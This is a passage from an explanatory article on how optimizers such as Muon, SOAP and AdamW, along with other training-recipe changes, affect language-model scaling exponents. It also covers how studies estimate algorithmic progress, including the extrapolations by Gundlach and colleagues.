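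The amount of training data also affects the comparison. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW grew when they trained a model of the same size on more text. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP overtook it at higher ratios. A single multiplier for an optimizer therefore doesn't account for scale or the ratio of data to model size.

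### Results from 2026

Newer studies haven't settled whether a recipe keeps its advantage at scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fitted pure power laws to mixture-of-experts models and found loss exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. At a loss of 2.635, Muon's multiplier was 1.55 (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63) and the modified version's was 2.01. The study concludes that the optimizers shift the curve without making it steeper. But a difference of only 0.002 between two exponents near 0.05 would change the multiplier by a factor of 1.6 over five orders of magnitude in compute.

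Ferbach and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew to 2.6 billion parameters. They used the same batch size for every model, so larger models had smaller batches relative to their critical batch size, and Muon helps least when the batch is relatively small.

Their own optimizer, ADANA, became more useful with scale and reached a multiplier of about 1.4. Unlike AdamW's, ADANA's memory of past gradients lengthens during training so that it keeps covering a similar fraction of the run so far. A constant called κ limits how strongly the accumulated gradients affect each update. ADANA's advantage shrank at larger scales when κ was 0.75, as Muon's did, but grew when κ was 0.85. Changing a single setting can therefore change whether an optimizer's multiplier appears to rise or fall with scale.

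*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, reports the largest test, which used trillions of tokens and models of up to 72 billion parameters, with about 8 billion active for each token. Muon and SOAP both beat AdamW, and they continued to train well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. In the largest model, each token goes to 6 of 512 experts, so an expert would process only about 1.2 million tokens of such a batch. The large batch is therefore mainly a problem for the layers that process every token. These results show that Muon can keep an advantage in large models with large batches, but they don't show that the advantage is a constant multiplier.

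Muon's approximation of UVᵀ may also need to change with model size, because Newton–Schulz iteration has trouble raising very small entries of Σ to one, and these entries shrink as models grow. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured them in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers they fall only as about N^(−0.25), so a hundredfold increase in model size would make them about 3 times smaller. But in some late layers they fall as fast as N^(−0.96), which would make them about 80 times smaller for the same increase. The paper predicts that the usual number of iterations will fail in those late layers at the scale of the largest current models. DeepSeek-V4 already uses a more accurate version of the iteration.

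An advantage in pretraining loss may not last through later training either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. They attribute the reversal to the gap between the correct token's score and the scores of wrong tokens, relative to how widely the wrong scores vary. A larger gap should survive fine-tuning better. AdamW's gap was smaller than Muon's with little pretraining data but larger with a lot.

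### Does the data or the recipe set the exponent?

If the training text alone determined the exponent, every improvement to the recipe would only shift the curve, and the improvement's multiplier would be the same at every scale. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues is early evidence for this view. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers.

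Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give the idea a theoretical basis. Their argument covers the case where only the amount of data limits the loss, and it uses two measurable properties of a text:

- The next token becomes easier to predict with more context. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
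- Tokens that are farther apart are less strongly related. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).

A model can learn to use a distant token only if its correlation with the next one stands out from sampling noise. With P tokens of training text, the noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest context that the model can use:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

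Substituting n* into the first property gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). For example, if γ were 0.3 and β were 1, a hundredfold increase in text would make the usable context ten times longer and halve the reducible loss.

The formula has no constants to fit to the loss curve. Its predictions closely matched the measured exponents of small transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on Wikipedia articles. Estimates of γ were about the same for three variants of the transformer. These results are good evidence that the text matters, but both datasets are far smaller and less varied than the text that developers use for large models. The theory also doesn't directly give the loss exponent for compute, because it predicts an exponent for data.

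The recipe matters even in this theory, which assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues say that this depends on the architecture, and they expect shallow networks, for example, to fail at it. If the theory is right, the text sets the exponent for any recipe that learns well enough, and other recipes have a worse exponent. But text statistics can't be the only cause of power laws, because Barkeshli and colleagues found them even in models trained on random walks, which lack the statistical structure of text.

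Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are fairly consistent with this. They compared a modern transformer, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the standard type of language network before transformers. The models had at most 29 million parameters. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the loss exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer without the improvements and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

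Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two transformers as negligible. But if the exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 are taken literally, the modern recipe's advantage would grow 1.7-fold over five orders of magnitude, which is more than the entire advantage most studies find for Muon.

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) argue that the optimizer can change the exponent too. They studied a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer. With inputs meant to resemble language, the loss fell with model size N as N^(−0.12) for plain gradient descent, N^(−0.16) for a stand-in for AdamW and N^(−0.31) for a stand-in for Muon. They attribute the difference to plain gradient descent learning the strongest patterns first and leaving the weak ones unfinished, while Muon learns them at more equal rates.

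Part of the gap may come from training length. Plain gradient descent and the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon all took 2,000 steps at every model size, so the slower optimizers may not have finished training the larger models. The uncertainty for gradient descent was also large, at ±0.07. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to language models, and cite the shrinking advantage found by Wen and colleagues as a reason for doubt.

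Tests on actual language models conflict, possibly because of batch size. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. Its loss fell faster with data under Muon than under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient without rescaling it. Gundlach and colleagues compared SGD with AdamW and found almost the same scaling exponent for both. The first study used batches of about a million tokens and the second about 16,000. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD with larger batches, so Muon's steeper curve in the first study may partly reflect SGD's poor performance at large batch sizes. Neither experiment compares Muon with AdamW.

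### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters often combine many improvements into a single multiplier for the whole field. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated from published results that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this figure by testing the improvements directly.

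Small-scale experiments could explain very little of the overall gain. Most of the changes tested gave gains of less than 2x. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x because some overlap. Adding estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76x.

The total became much larger when they extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

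| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Other changes, whose multipliers don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic axis. The second entry, 3.7, comes from the published Chinchilla constants, while the refitted constants give about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the first entry by dividing their measured gain over LSTMs by the second, so using the refitted constants would raise the first entry and leave the total the same.

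The revised total is about a seventh of the earlier estimate, but the experiments can't rule out the earlier one. Their largest runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed and changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers. Whitfill argued separately, in a 2025 note, that the historical data mix the effects of better algorithms with those of larger compute budgets, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate of 22,000 about tenfold.

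The choice of baseline can change the measured rate of progress as much as the total. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their multiplier over ordinary transformers stays at 2, which makes the annual rate of progress zero. All the growth over LSTMs comes from larger compute budgets, which increase the advantage of the transformer, an architecture from 2017.

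A forecast that adds a fixed yearly gain from algorithms to a separate gain from compute may therefore count some of the same growth twice. It would also miss that slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress. Developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for a decade.
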